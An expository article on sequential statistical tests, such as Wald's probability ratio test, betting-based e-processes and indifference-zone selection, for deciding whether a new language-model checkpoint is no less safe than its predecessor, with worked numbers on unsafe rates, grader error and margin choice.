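# Indifference-zone sequential tests for whether a new model checkpoint is no less safe than its predecessor

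## What it means to test that a new checkpoint is no less safe

A checkpoint is a saved version of a language model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers save checkpoints throughout training and produce more afterwards by fine-tuning the model (training it further on a smaller, more specific set of data) to add skills or fix faults. The checkpoint in use is the incumbent, and a new one that might replace it is the candidate. The candidate may be less safe than the incumbent. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small open models on two collections of ordinary instructions with no safety-related questions in them. All four resulting models complied with more harmful requests than the originals had.

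Developers look for such losses with a safety evaluation. They send the model a list of prompts, a grader labels each response safe or unsafe, and the score is the share of unsafe responses, called the unsafe rate. Fraser and colleagues used SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 requests that a safe model should refuse, ten from each of 44 categories of harm, with a second language model as the grader. If a model's true unsafe rate is 4%, its score on 440 prompts has a standard error (the typical distance between a measured value and the true one) of 0.93 percentage points. A developer therefore cannot reliably detect a one-point rise by subtracting one checkpoint's score from the other's.

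### Where the noise comes from

Those 0.93 points combine two kinds of noise, which Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates. Data noise comes from the choice of prompts: another 440 requests, just as reasonable, would include more or fewer of the ones on which this model fails. Prediction noise comes from the responses. A language model writes by drawing each next word at random from a list of probabilities, so the same prompt can meet with a refusal on one run and compliance on the next. The two add up:

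total variance = variance across prompts of the average outcome + average variance between responses to one prompt

Averaging several responses per prompt reduces prediction noise, but only adding prompts reduces data noise. Wang also warns against trusting a plot of scores for successive checkpoints. Every point uses the same questions, so even large data noise doesn't make the curve fluctuate. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. According to a summary by the trade outlet Executive Gov, the first is performance on a fixed set of questions and the second is performance on the wider population of similar questions. A release decision nearly always concerns the wider population. Ten variants of one request carry less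 information about that population than ten separate requests, and *Beyond Point Estimates* (Hong, Lim and Bae, 2026) shows that formulas that ignore such clusters understate the noise.

Prediction noise can be substantial for refusals. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to four mid-sized models, 20 times each, varying the random seed and the temperature (which controls how random the word choice is). Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of prompts received more than one label from refusal, partial compliance and full compliance. The instability was concentrated in borderline requests. For one model, 89% of the copyright-related prompts were unstable, compared with none of the self-harm prompts.

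A model's output can vary between runs even at temperature zero, where it always takes the most probable word. Computers round the results of arithmetic, and the rounding depends on the order of operations, which changes with the hardware and with the number of requests a server handles together. When two words are nearly tied, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the response follows from that choice. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports different outputs at temperature zero across 12 combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. The effect on safety scores is less clear. Larsen found that 5% to 12% of prompts changed label over five runs at temperature zero. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, changed only how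 the server batched the requests, and the automatic labels on safety prompts changed 0.51% of the time. A reviewer read 63 suspect cases and accepted 17 as real changes of behaviour, which lowered the estimate to about 0.16%. The other 46 (73%) were grader errors, such as counting a reworded refusal as a change of behaviour.

The grader may be the largest source of error. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three language models grade 141 responses from a safety benchmark on which 94% of responses were safe. The choice of grader accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the overall score, and disagreements between graders over particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. Adding prompts does not reduce the variance due to the choice of grader. The usual standard errors omit this variance, and they were 53%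 to 70% too small in Messing's safety and political-ideology applications.

A grader that errs equally on both checkpoints preserves their order, but one whose error rates differ between them can reverse it. Suppose a grader catches 90% of unsafe responses and wrongly flags 2% of the incumbent's safe ones. An incumbent with a true unsafe rate of 4% then scores 0.9 × 4% + 2% × 96%, or 5.52%. If the candidate words its refusals in a style the grader handles better, the grader might wrongly flag only 1% of its safe responses. With a true unsafe rate of 5%, the candidate then scores 5.45%, so the less safe checkpoint looks slightly safer. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal in real data, on biology questions, after correcting two models' scores with a single shared estimate of the grader's error rates. A larger evaluation doesn't remove this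 bias and only makes the wrong answer look more certain.

Training also adds randomness. Fraser and colleagues repeated each fine-tuning run with five random seeds, and in the most extreme case the share of harmful requests fulfilled was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. A developer testing one saved checkpoint can ignore this variation because the weights are fixed. But it matters to anyone who wants to conclude that a training recipe is safe, or who retrains after the test and assumes the result still holds.

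### The difference under test and the two errors

An unsafe response scores 1 and a safe one scores 0. The paired difference on a prompt is the candidate's score minus the incumbent's, so it is +1 if only the candidate's response is unsafe, −1 if only the incumbent's is, and 0 if the scores are equal. The true mean of this difference, D, is the candidate's unsafe rate minus the incumbent's, so a positive D means the candidate is less safe. The average difference over the tested prompts, D̂, estimates D. Running both checkpoints on the same prompts cancels much of the noise from prompts that are hard for both.

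No finite test can tell a D of exactly zero from a D slightly above zero, so the developer has to choose a margin, δ, which is the smallest rise in the unsafe rate that counts as unacceptable. If D is zero or negative, the candidate is no less safe and the right decision is to release it. If D is δ or more, the right decision is to hold it back. The indifference zone lies between 0 and δ, where the developer tolerates either decision. A false release is the release of a candidate with D at or above δ, and its probability must be at most α. A false hold is the holding back of a candidate with D at or below zero, and its probability must be at most β.

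A running example will serve throughout. The incumbent gives unsafe responses to 4% of prompts, the margin is 1 percentage point, and both error limits are 5%. The flip rate, the share of prompts on which the two checkpoints get different outcomes, is 2%. Everything a paired comparison can reveal sits in those flips:

| Outcome on a prompt | Candidate equally safe (D = 0) | Candidate at the margin (D = 1 point) |
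|---|---|---|
| Both unsafe | 3% | 3.5% |
| Only the candidate unsafe | 1% | 1.5% |
| Only the incumbent unsafe | 1% | 0.5% |
| Both safe | 95% | 94.5% |

In 1,000 prompts a developer can expect about 20 flips, split ten to ten if the candidate is as safe as the incumbent and fifteen to five if it is bad enough to hold back. That is little evidence for telling the two cases apart. In Kadadekar's figures, the real change on 0.16% of prompts is small beside a 2% flip rate, but the 0.51% in the uncorrected labels would be about a quarter of that rate, even with no change in the model.

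### Three release rules

Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, distinguish three rules that are easy to confuse in practice. With σ for the standard error of D̂, and z = 1.645 for a 5% limit, they are:

- Point estimate: release if D̂ ≤ δ.
- No detected harm: release if D̂ − zσ ≤ δ.
- Non-inferiority: release if D̂ + zσ ≤ δ.

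The point-estimate rule uses the measured difference without allowing for sampling error. Under the no-detected-harm rule, the developer releases unless the data show convincingly that the rise exceeds the margin. Under the non-inferiority rule, the developer releases only if the data rule out a rise that large. The last two rules differ only in whether they subtract an allowance for sampling error from the measured rise or add it before comparing the result with the margin. When the data are inconclusive, the developer therefore releases under the no-detected-harm rule but not under the non-inferiority rule.

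Zhang and colleagues give an example with normally distributed estimates. Higher scores are better in their example, the reverse of D. The candidate's true change is −0.20, a loss four times the tolerated 0.05, and the standard error is 0.10. The no-detected-harm rule permits release if the measured change plus 0.1645 is at least −0.05, which means a measured change of −0.2145 or better. The true change is above that threshold, so the candidate is released with probability about 0.558. The non-inferiority rule requires a measured change of at least +0.1145, more than three standard errors above the true change, so the probability of release falls to about 0.00083.

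The same formulas, with only the standard error varied, give these chances of releasing the harmful candidate:

| Standard error | Point estimate | No detected harm | Non-inferiority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.088 | below 0.00001 |
| 0.10 | 0.067 | 0.558 | 0.00083 |
| 0.20 | 0.227 | 0.815 | 0.008 |
| 0.40 | 0.354 | 0.898 | 0.022 |

As the standard error grows, a harmful candidate becomes more likely to pass under every rule, but the probability rises towards 95% under the no-detected-harm rule and only towards 5% under non-inferiority. Noise widens the range of true values compatible with the data, and a wide range nearly always includes some harmless ones. A developer who releases whenever harmless values remain possible can therefore get almost anything through by testing on fewer prompts. Zhang and colleagues' simulations show the same pattern. "We found no significant regression"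 is therefore a weak statement unless the size of the evaluation is also reported.

Non-inferiority testing comes from drug trials. In the FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), the null hypothesis, the claim that stands until the data refute it, is that the new drug is worse than the established one by the margin or more. Hong and colleagues apply the same test to a candidate model and a reference model run on shared data. A drug can pass even when the trial shows it to be worse than its comparator, as long as it is worse by less than the margin, and the FDA gives an example of this. In the running example, "no less safe" means that the candidate is less safe by under one point, if it is less safe at all, so a candidate with a true rise of half a point can properly be released.

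The rule can hold back safe candidates. On 440 prompts, the standard error in the running example is 0.67 points, and a candidate exactly as safe as the incumbent would fail the non-inferiority test 56% of the time. Bringing these false holds down to 5% as well requires the margin to span 2 × 1.645 standard errors, which takes about 2,165 prompts. With that many prompts, the developer releases the candidate if D̂ is at most half a point, that is, if harmful flips outnumber helpful ones by no more than ten.

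The rule also doesn't protect against an evaluation that misses harm. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), a draft for consultation, warns that an insensitive trial makes two treatments look more alike than they are. This makes a superiority trial fail, but it makes a non-inferiority trial falsely succeed. Similarly, if a grader misses half of all unsafe responses, a true rise of one point appears as half a point, which is right at the cutoff, so a candidate that should pass 5% of the time passes about half the time.

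### Choosing the margin

We have taken δ as given so far, but calculation alone cannot determine it. The FDA's account of reteplase, a drug that dissolves clots after a heart attack, gives an example. Earlier trials indicated that the established drug, streptokinase, lowered mortality by 2.6 percentage points, with a cautious estimate of 2.1. Clinicians then judged how many extra deaths would be tolerable and decided that a new drug should keep at least half of the 2.1-point benefit, which set the margin at 1.05 points.

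The same recipe would set too loose a margin for checkpoints. Suppose a model without safety training complies with 80% of harmful requests and the incumbent with 4%. Requiring a new checkpoint to keep half of that improvement would permit an unsafe rate of 42%. The European Medicines Agency says that a large effect does not make a large loss of it acceptable, and where safety is at stake it wants a clinical justification for the margin, such as "an acceptable increase in risk". (The FDA's guidance explicitly excludes drug safety.) For a language model, the corresponding justification starts from the consequences of unsafe responses. If users send a million requests of the tested kind, a rise of one percentage point in the unsafe rate means 10,000 more unsafe responses. A developer might well accept that increase for insults but not for help with weapons. For this sort of reason, Zhang and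 colleagues allow each category its own tolerance, and require the developer to set them all before seeing the test results.

However, halving the margin quadruples the number of prompts needed, to about 8,660 in the running example. A developer with only 440 prompts could meet both error limits by widening the margin to 2.2 points, which means accepting a rise from 4% to 6.2%. The European Medicines Agency calls it bad practice to choose an arbitrary margin because a trial of feasible size can achieve it, and advises admitting that the trial cannot show what it set out to show. That seems right for checkpoints too, because a margin chosen to fit the number of available prompts is not based on harm.

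### Looking more than once

An ordinary test's 5% error limit holds only if the developer looks at the results once, at a sample size fixed in advance. But a developer who needs 2,165 prompts will want to look earlier, because running the rest wastes money if the candidate is already clearly fine or clearly bad after 1,000.

Suppose a candidate is exactly at the margin, and the developer applies the non-inferiority rule halfway through the test and again at the end, releasing the candidate if it passes either time. At each look, it has a 5% chance of passing by luck. Because the two looks share half their data, it passes both with probability about 2%, so the chance of a false release is about 5 + 5 − 2, or 8%. With five equally spaced looks the chance is about 13%, and with ten about 17%. A developer who kept adding prompts and checking without end would be certain to release such a candidate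 at some point, because a fluctuating average eventually strays past any fixed number of standard errors. Stopping early on a run of bad results raises the chance of a false hold in the same way.

Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by having a failed test end the attempt. The incumbent stays in place, and another try needs new data or a sequential design fixed in advance. In a sequential design, the developer may look at the results after every batch, or after every prompt, and each time release the candidate, hold it back or continue testing. The cutoffs are stricter than those of a single test, so that both error limits hold over the whole run, whenever it stops.

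## Theory: tests that accept, reject or continue

The theory of such tests begins with Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test. Wald belonged to a group of statisticians at Columbia University that advised the US Department of Defense during the Second World War. *Testing randomness* (2019) dates his design to April 1943. A restricted report circulated that year (Lai, *Martingales in Sequential Analysis and Time Series, 1945–1985*, 2009), and Wald published the public version in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945).

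### Wald's test

The test compares two exact claims about the candidate: that D is 0, and that D is δ. After each prompt the developer computes the likelihood ratio, R, which is the probability of all the results so far if D = 0, divided by their probability if D = δ. An R of 10 means that the results are ten times as probable for an equally safe candidate as for one at the margin. The rule has two cutoffs:

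- Release if R ≥ (1 − β)/α.
- Hold if R ≤ β/(1 − α).
- Otherwise, run another prompt.

With both error limits at 5%, the cutoffs for R are 19 and 1/19. The logarithm of R is easier to work with because each prompt adds a term to a running total. On that scale, the cutoffs are +2.94 and −2.94.

To apply this to the running example, treat the paired difference X as normally distributed with variance 0.02. (X² is 1 on a flip and 0 otherwise, so the variance is almost exactly the flip rate.) Each prompt then adds

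δ(δ/2 − X)/variance = 0.5 × (0.005 − X)

to the total. A harmful flip, where only the candidate's response is unsafe, subtracts 0.4975. A helpful flip adds 0.5025, and a prompt without a flip adds 0.0025. If S is the number of harmful flips minus the number of helpful ones after n prompts, the developer releases once S ≤ n/200 − 5.89 and holds once S ≥ n/200 + 5.89. After 1,000 prompts, that means releasing if helpful flips lead by at least one, and holding if harmful flips lead by at least eleven. A candidate that never flips at all passes after 1,178 prompts.

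### Why the boundaries limit the errors

Coad (2020), in *Topics in the Design of Experiments*, gives the argument in a few lines. Consider every sequence of results that ends in release. Each one ends with R at 19 or more, so each is at least 19 times as probable when D = 0 as when D = δ. Adding up all these sequences gives

P(release if D = 0) ≥ 19 × P(release if D = δ).

The left side cannot exceed 1, so the probability of a false release is at most 1/19, or 5.26%. The same argument with the roles reversed gives the same limit for a false hold. If R always landed exactly on a cutoff, the inequalities would be equalities, and solving them would give 5% for both errors.

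R usually jumps past the cutoff, which statisticians call overshoot. Fischer and Ramdas (2024), in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*, point out that Wald's cutoffs therefore don't strictly guarantee the intended limits. The two error probabilities total at most 10%, but either could be as high as 5.26%. Cutoffs of 1/α and β, here 20 and 1/20, do guarantee both limits. In the running example, they add only about 24 prompts on average when the candidate is equally safe, so a developer who has promised a 5% limit has little reason to avoid them.

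The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test* notes that these error bounds also hold for dependent observations, provided that R is the correct ratio for the dependent data. If a developer runs ten variants of one request and multiplies their ratios as if they were independent, R is wrong and the bounds are no longer guaranteed.

### How many prompts it takes

Wald's equation gives the average length of the test. If the steps are independent with the same mean, and the decision to stop never depends on future steps, the average final total equals the average step times the average number of steps. When D = 0, the average step is 0.5 × 0.005, or 0.0025. The total ends at +2.94 in 95% of tests and at −2.94 in 5%, so its average is 2.65. The test therefore takes 2.65/0.0025 prompts on average, or about 1,060. The average length is the same at D = δ, where the steps average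 −0.0025.

A fixed-size test with the same limits needs 2,165 prompts. Doerks, Ekström and Wang (2026), in *The relative efficiency of sequential tests*, calculate the saving from sequential testing for a continuous version of the problem, which amounts to the normal approximation used here. The saving is 51% at 5% error limits and 58% at 1% limits, however noisy the data. For equal error limits it always lies between 36% and 75%, but the upper end is impractical because even a 70% saving requires error limits of about two in ten million.

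A developer who fears false releases more than false holds might choose α = 1% and β = 10%. The cutoffs for the running total are then +4.50 and −2.29. The fixed-size test needs about 2,600 prompts, while the sequential test averages about 1,530 when D = 0 and 890 when D = δ. The sequential test holds back a bad candidate quickly because the developer requires less evidence to hold a candidate than to release it.

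Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* that any test whose two error probabilities are no larger than those of Wald's test needs at least as many observations on average, both when D = 0 and when D = δ. The proof is short when there is no overshoot. Suppose a test of any design has error probabilities of 5%. It then ends in release 95% of the time when D = 0 and 5% of the time when D = δ. Coad shows from this that the logarithm of R at stopping must average at least 2.65 when D = 0. Since the average step is 0.0025, Wald's equation implies that the test needs at least 1,060 prompts on average, which is exactly what Wald's test takes.

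When there is overshoot, this argument leaves a gap, which *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) relates to the spread of the overshoot. Wald and Wolfowitz closed the gap with a different argument. They took a weighted sum of the two error probabilities and the two average sample sizes, and showed that for suitable weights no test has a lower sum than Wald's. A test with no larger error probabilities and smaller average sample sizes would have a lower sum, so no such test exists.

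A developer will rarely meet all the theorem's conditions. Both claims must specify the distribution of the data completely, the observations must be independent and identically distributed, and the test is optimal only if one of the two claims is exactly true. A claim such as "D is one point" does not specify the flip rate, and a real candidate's D can take any value, not just the two claimed.

### The slow middle

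When D is half a point, midway between 0 and δ, the average step is zero, so Wald's equation cannot give the average number of prompts. Wald's *Some Improvements in Setting Limits for the Expected Number of Observations* derives separate limits for cases near this one. The total no longer drifts towards either boundary and reaches one only by chance. The average number of steps a random walk without drift takes is the square of the distance to the boundary divided by the variance of one step. That variance is 0.25 × 0.02, or 0.005, so the average is 2.94²/0.005, about 1,730 prompts.

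The same theory gives the chance of release and the average length for other values of D:

| True rise in the unsafe rate (points) | Chance of release | Average prompts |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 99.7% | 590 |
| 0 | 95% | 1,060 |
| 0.25 | 81% | 1,480 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1,730 |
| 0.75 | 19% | 1,480 |
| 1 | 5% | 1,060 |
| 1.5 | 0.3% | 590 |

The sequential test therefore uses the most prompts on candidates in the middle of the zone, where the decision matters least, a drawback that Anderson pointed out in *A Modification of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (1960). With both error limits at 5%, it still needs fewer prompts on average for these candidates than the fixed-size test. With both at 0.1%, it averages about 9,540 prompts in the middle of the zone, compared with about 7,640 for the fixed-size test, though it averages only about 2,760 at the ends.

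Anderson's remedy was to replace the two constant boundaries with sloping lines and cap the number of observations, which considerably shortened the test between the two hypotheses. If the lines converge, the region in which testing continues is a triangle. Gary Lorden's remedy uses a third value of D between 0 and δ. The developer releases as soon as the evidence for this middle value over δ is strong enough, and holds as soon as the evidence for it over 0 is strong enough. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, with a well-chosen middle value this comes close to minimising the largest average sample size as the error limits shrink.

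### Capping the test

Wald's test ends with probability 1, but it has no longest possible length, and a developer has a finite stock of prompts. Suppose the developer stops at a cap and holds back any candidate that is still undecided. The normal approximation gives these results for the running example:

| Cap (prompts) | Undecided at D = 0 or δ | Undecided at D = half a point | False releases | False holds |
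|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,165 | 8.6% | 27% | 4.6% | 13.2% |
| 3,000 | 2.8% | 15% | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| 4,000 | 0.7% | 7% | 5.0% | 5.7% |

With this rule, a cap can only reduce false releases, because it removes some chances to release and adds none. This is true even if the developer runs out of money halfway and has to improvise the cap. However, the cap increases false holds, and the increase is large if the cap equals the size of the fixed test.

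A developer could instead settle undecided cases with an ordinary non-inferiority test on all 2,165 prompts. Both error rates then come to about 6.8%, which breaks the limit on false releases because a bad candidate has two ways to pass. To keep that limit, the developer would need to widen the boundaries. Petersen (1980) showed in *Truncation and acceptance rules for sequential tests of a Bernoulli parameter* that every sequential test of a single yes-or-no rate has a natural cap at which the desired limits still hold.

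If the test reaches the cap without a decision, holding the candidate back is the better default under a non-inferiority standard, because it has not been shown to be safe enough. The cap also shortens tests in the indifference zone, where they run longest. For a half-point rise, a cap of 2,165 prompts reduces the average from 1,730 prompts to about 1,350.

### Counting only the flips

The normal approximation is crude for data that consist almost entirely of zeros. An exact version of Wald's test looks only at the flips and asks what share of them are harmful. If the flip rate is f, then D equals f times the harmful share minus f times the helpful share, so

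harmful share = 1/2 + D/(2f).

When f is 2%, the harmful share of flips is 0.5 if D = 0 and 0.75 if D = δ. A helpful flip therefore multiplies R by 0.5/0.25, or 2, and a harmful flip multiplies it by 0.5/0.75, or 2/3. Prompts without a flip leave R unchanged. Five helpful flips in a row are enough for release, and eight harmful ones for a hold.

Each helpful flip adds 0.693 to the log likelihood ratio, and each harmful flip subtracts 0.405. The average step per flip is 0.144 when D = 0 and −0.131 when D = δ, so the test takes an average of about 18.4 flips when D = 0 and 20.3 when D = δ. At one flip per 50 prompts, that is roughly 920 and 1,010 prompts. The average rises to about 1,540 prompts at the value of D between 0 and δ where the test is slowest. Real averages will be somewhat higher, because steps this large noticeably overshoot a boundary at 2.94.

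The developer seems to save between 50 and 190 prompts on average, but may release less safe candidates too often if the assumed flip rate is wrong, because converting a margin of one point to a share of 0.75 depends on that rate. If the true rate is 4%, a candidate that is one point less safe has a harmful share of 1/2 + 0.01/0.08, or 0.625. This is very close to the share at which the test built for 0.75 has no drift, so the test releases the candidate about half the time, when the limit was 5%.

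Grader errors can also raise the false release probability. If wrong labels add half a percentage point of spurious flips, split evenly between the two directions, the harmful share at the margin falls to about 0.70 and the false release probability rises to about one in six. This is easy to miss because evenly split errors don't change the measured average difference.

The developer can play safe by assuming a high flip rate. A test built for 4% compares shares of 0.5 and 0.625, which are harder to tell apart, and takes about 82 flips when D = 0. If the true flip rate is only 2%, that means about 4,100 prompts. Estimating the rate during the test helps only a little, since 1,000 prompts give about 20 flips, with a standard error of more than four. (The normal version depends on the flip rate too, through its variance, though the margin itself does not move when the rate does.)

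### Betting against the candidate's being unsafe

A newer family of tests removes the need to know the flip rate. Richter, He and colleagues (2024) use such a test in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* and explain it through gambling. A bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and stakes part of it on each observation, at odds that would give no expected profit if the null hypothesis were true. If the bettor gets rich, the null hypothesis is probably false. The bettor's wealth is an e-process, a running measure of evidence whose expected value under the null hypothesis is at most 1, no matter when the test stops.

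For a release decision, the null hypothesis is that D is δ or more. The developer chooses a stake λ, between 0 and 1/(1 − δ), and after each prompt multiplies the wealth by

1 + λ(δ − X).

The upper limit on λ keeps the wealth from going negative. The factor's expected value is 1 + λ(δ − D), which is at most 1 whenever D is at least δ, regardless of the flip rate. The developer releases the new checkpoint when the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20.

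Ville's inequality, from 1939, proves that this limits false releases to 5%. Suppose the candidate is at or beyond the margin, and the developer stops when the wealth first reaches 20, or after n prompts if it hasn't. No stopping plan can make a game with no expected profit profitable, so the average wealth at stopping is at most 1. Because wealth is never negative, this average is also at least 20 times the probability of reaching 20, so that probability is at most 1/20. This holds for every n, so it also holds for a test with no limit on the number of prompts. Wald's R is an e-process when D = δ, which is why a cutoff of 1/α gave a strict guarantee earlier.

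The developer holds the candidate back if a second process reaches 1/β. This process has the null hypothesis that D is zero or less, and its factor is 1 + λ′X, with λ′ between 0 and 1. The expected factor is 1 + λ′D, which is at most 1 for any candidate that is no less safe, so the same proof limits the probability of a false hold. The developer runs both processes on the same prompts and acts on whichever reaches its threshold first.

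#### What the guarantee costs

The stake determines how fast the evidence grows. When D = 0 and the flip rate is 2%, the best fixed stake for release is about λ = 0.42. A helpful flip then multiplies the wealth by 1.42, a harmful flip by 0.59, and a prompt without a flip by 1.004. The logarithm of the wealth rises by an average of 0.00227 per prompt and has to reach log 20, or 3.00, which takes about 1,320 prompts. Wald's test needed about 1,060 in its normal form and 920 with flips only. This test needs more partly because it doesn't assume a flip rate and partly because its threshold is stricter.

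With a poorly chosen stake, the test needs many more prompts, averaging about 3,300 at λ = 0.1. At λ = 0.8, a single harmful flip removes nearly four fifths of the wealth. The wealth then tends to shrink even when the candidate is safe, so the test may never end in release.

The method is useful when the developer is wrong about the flip rate, because the false release limit stays at 5%. If the rate is 4% and the developer keeps λ at 0.42, an equally safe candidate takes about 8,000 prompts to pass, compared with about 2,460 at a stake suited to that rate. The flips-only version of Wald's test, given the same wrong assumption, released unacceptable candidates about half the time. A developer can also adjust the stake as results come in, as long as each stake is fixed before its prompt. Richter and colleagues train a small neural network on the earlier batches to choose the next bet.

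The hold process needs fewer prompts. At D = δ its best stake is λ′ = 0.5, which multiplies the wealth by 1.5 on a harmful flip and by 0.5 on a helpful one. These multipliers are the reciprocals of the flips-only ratios, so the e-process loses no efficiency here by being more general. It takes about 1,145 prompts. Its error limit doesn't depend on the flip rate, because harmful and helpful flips are equally likely when D = 0, whatever the rate. Only the release decision involves a margin in percentage points.

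With these stakes, both processes tend to shrink if the true rise is between about 0.513 and 0.524 points, so the test can run forever and the developer needs a cap here too. Wald's test has no such gap. As before, holding back the new checkpoint if the test reaches the cap preserves the limit on false releases.

Each prompt's expected difference must also satisfy the null hypothesis given everything that came before. Drawing prompts from the target population and running them in random order meets this condition. Running the harmless categories first violates it. If a candidate has become worse only at refusing weapons requests, the test could then collect enough evidence to release it before running any of those requests.

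Ville's inequality still wastes a little evidence when the wealth overshoots 20. Fischer and Ramdas recover it with a method they call boosting. If the wealth in the flips-only test is 12, a helpful flip would double it to 24, but the developer needs only 20. Capping the wealth at 20 frees some expected value for the other outcome. At the margin, where three quarters of flips are harmful, a harmful flip can then leave 9.33 instead of 8 while the bet remains fair. The boosted test never stops later than the original and keeps the same error limit. Boosting requires the distribution of the factors under the null hypothesis, so it suits the flips-only test better than the version with an unknown flip rate.

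### Looking only at planned points

Medical trials more often use group-sequential tests, in which researchers look at the data at a few planned points. *Should I Stop or Should I Go* (Adam, Yin and colleagues, 2023) contrasts these with tests built for continuous monitoring, such as Wald's and the betting tests. Pocock's method uses an equally strict cutoff at every look, while O'Brien and Fleming's starts very strict and relaxes towards the end. Alpha-spending methods fix how much of the 5% error allowance researchers may use by each stage of the trial.

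Adam and colleagues give an O'Brien–Fleming cutoff of 2.37 standard errors for a single look halfway and a 5% limit. The cutoff at the end is 2.37/√2, or about 1.68, barely stricter than the 1.645 of a test that looks only at the end. In the running example, the developer would look after about 1,080 prompts and release if D̂ were at least 2.37 standard errors below the margin, which in practice requires more helpful flips than harmful ones. An equally safe candidate passes at this point about 48% of the time. Such a candidate then needs about 1,640 prompts on average if the design has no early hold, and the probability of a false hold stays close to 5%.

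That is more than Wald's test needs, but a developer who runs prompts in large parallel batches cannot stop after every prompt anyway. Wald's test and the e-processes remain valid if the developer looks only after each batch, though they then stop later than they could have. Group-sequential cutoffs take advantage of the limited number of looks, so they are less wasteful when looks are few, but the developer has to keep to the plan. A developer who reaches the end of a two-look design just short of the cutoff cannot add 500 prompts and look again, though an e-process would allow this.

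All of these tests concern an average, so they can miss harm concentrated in a subgroup. Adam and colleagues simulated trials with 2,000 participants and one O'Brien–Fleming look halfway through, in which the treatment harmed a tenth of the participants and had no effect on the rest. The trials stopped early less than 20% of the time, even when the harm to that tenth was as large as one standard deviation of the outcome. A developer who pools all categories of prompts into one D has the same problem. Testing each important category against its own margin reduces it but requires many more prompts.

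## Theory: indifference-zone selection against an incumbent

Wald's test in its usual form needs a known variance, so the developer has to know the flip rate in advance. A separate branch of statistics, ranking and selection, produced sequential tests that estimate the variance from the data. Its main users are engineers who compare designs, such as factory layouts or warehouse restocking rules, by running a random simulation of each one many times. The term "indifference zone" comes from this field.

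### Choosing the best of several systems

The standard test for several means checks whether they are all equal. Finding that they differ doesn't identify the largest. *A Single-Sample Multiple Decision Procedure for Ranking Means of Normal Populations* (Bechhofer, 1954) instead gives a procedure for choosing the system with the largest mean. The experimenter picks the system with the highest sample mean, using a sample large enough that this choice is correct with probability at least 1 − α whenever the best system's true mean exceeds the second best's by δ or more. If the gap is smaller, the experimenter doesn't mind which of the leading systems is chosen.

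Kim and Nelson (2003), in *Selecting the Best System*, give the sample size for independent, normally distributed data with the same known variance σ² in every system:

n = 2h²σ²/δ² observations per system

The constant h depends on α and the number of systems, and is 1.645 for two systems at α = 5%. The term 2σ² is the variance of the difference between two independent observations, so the developer can replace it with the variance of the paired difference when both checkpoints are run on the same prompts. In the running example, that variance is 0.02 and n is about 540 prompts.

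The fixed-size test described earlier needed 2,165 prompts, four times as many, because it limits both errors. Under Bechhofer's rule, the developer would keep whichever checkpoint scored better. A candidate one point less safe than the incumbent would be selected 5% of the time, as required, but a candidate exactly as safe would be selected only half the time. Either choice is correct if the aim is to pick the best system, since the two are tied, but a developer who wants to release equally safe candidates would make false holds on half of them.

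### Dropping the weaker systems early

A fixed sample size wastes observations when one system is clearly worse than another. In Paulson's *A Sequential Procedure for Selecting the Population with the Largest Mean* (1964), the experimenter takes one observation at a time from each remaining system, and drops a system when its total after r observations trails another's by more than a − λr, where a and λ are positive constants and λ < δ. If we plot the difference between two systems' totals against r, the region in which both remain is a triangle. It is widest at the start and closes at r = a/λ, when the experimenter drops the system with the lower total.

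The proof considers one pair of systems at a time. Suppose the better system leads by δ per observation on average. The experimenter drops it by mistake only if the difference in totals falls below −(a − λr) before the test ends. Hong and Nelson (2005), in *The tradeoff between sampling and switching*, state Paulson's bound on the probability of this:

P(wrongly dropping the better system) ≤ exp(−2(δ − λ)a/σ²),

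where σ² is now the variance of the difference between the two systems. With k systems, the best one has k − 1 rivals. If a is large enough to make each of these probabilities at most α/(k − 1), their sum is at most α.

Václav Fabian tightened Paulson's bound in 1974. Paulson's formula counts every path that ever touches the lower side of the triangle, including paths that touched the upper side first and so had already ended the test correctly. When λ = δ/2, the paths that eventually touch the lower side behave as if they had no drift, so by symmetry half of them touch the upper side first. The probability of error is then half of Paulson's bound, or ½exp(−aδ/σ²).

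Paulson's procedure still required every system to have the same variance. Kim and Nelson removed that requirement in 2001 by estimating a separate variance for the difference between each pair of systems. Fan, Hong and Nelson (2016) call that work the major milestone in sequential selection for computer simulation. Leading commercial simulation packages include Kim and Nelson's procedure, according to *Efficient Fully Sequential Indifference-Zone Procedures Using Properties of Multidimensional Brownian Motion* (Dieker and Kim, 2021).

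Kim and Nelson illustrate the procedure with five restocking policies and a δ of $1,000 in monthly cost. They dropped two policies after ten runs each and a third after 16, and compared the last two until run 98. This took 232 runs in total, versus 588 for a procedure that could drop policies only once, after the first ten runs.

### Comparison with a standard

A release decision isn't symmetric, because the incumbent stays in use unless the developer has good reason to replace it. Kim (2003), in *Comparison with a Standard via Fully Sequential Procedures*, adapts the method to this situation. One system is the standard, and the others are alternatives that might replace it. For scores where higher is better, the procedure has two guarantees:

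- If no alternative is better than the standard, the experimenter keeps the standard with probability at least 1 − α.
- If the best alternative beats both the standard and every other alternative by at least δ, the experimenter selects it with probability at least 1 − α.

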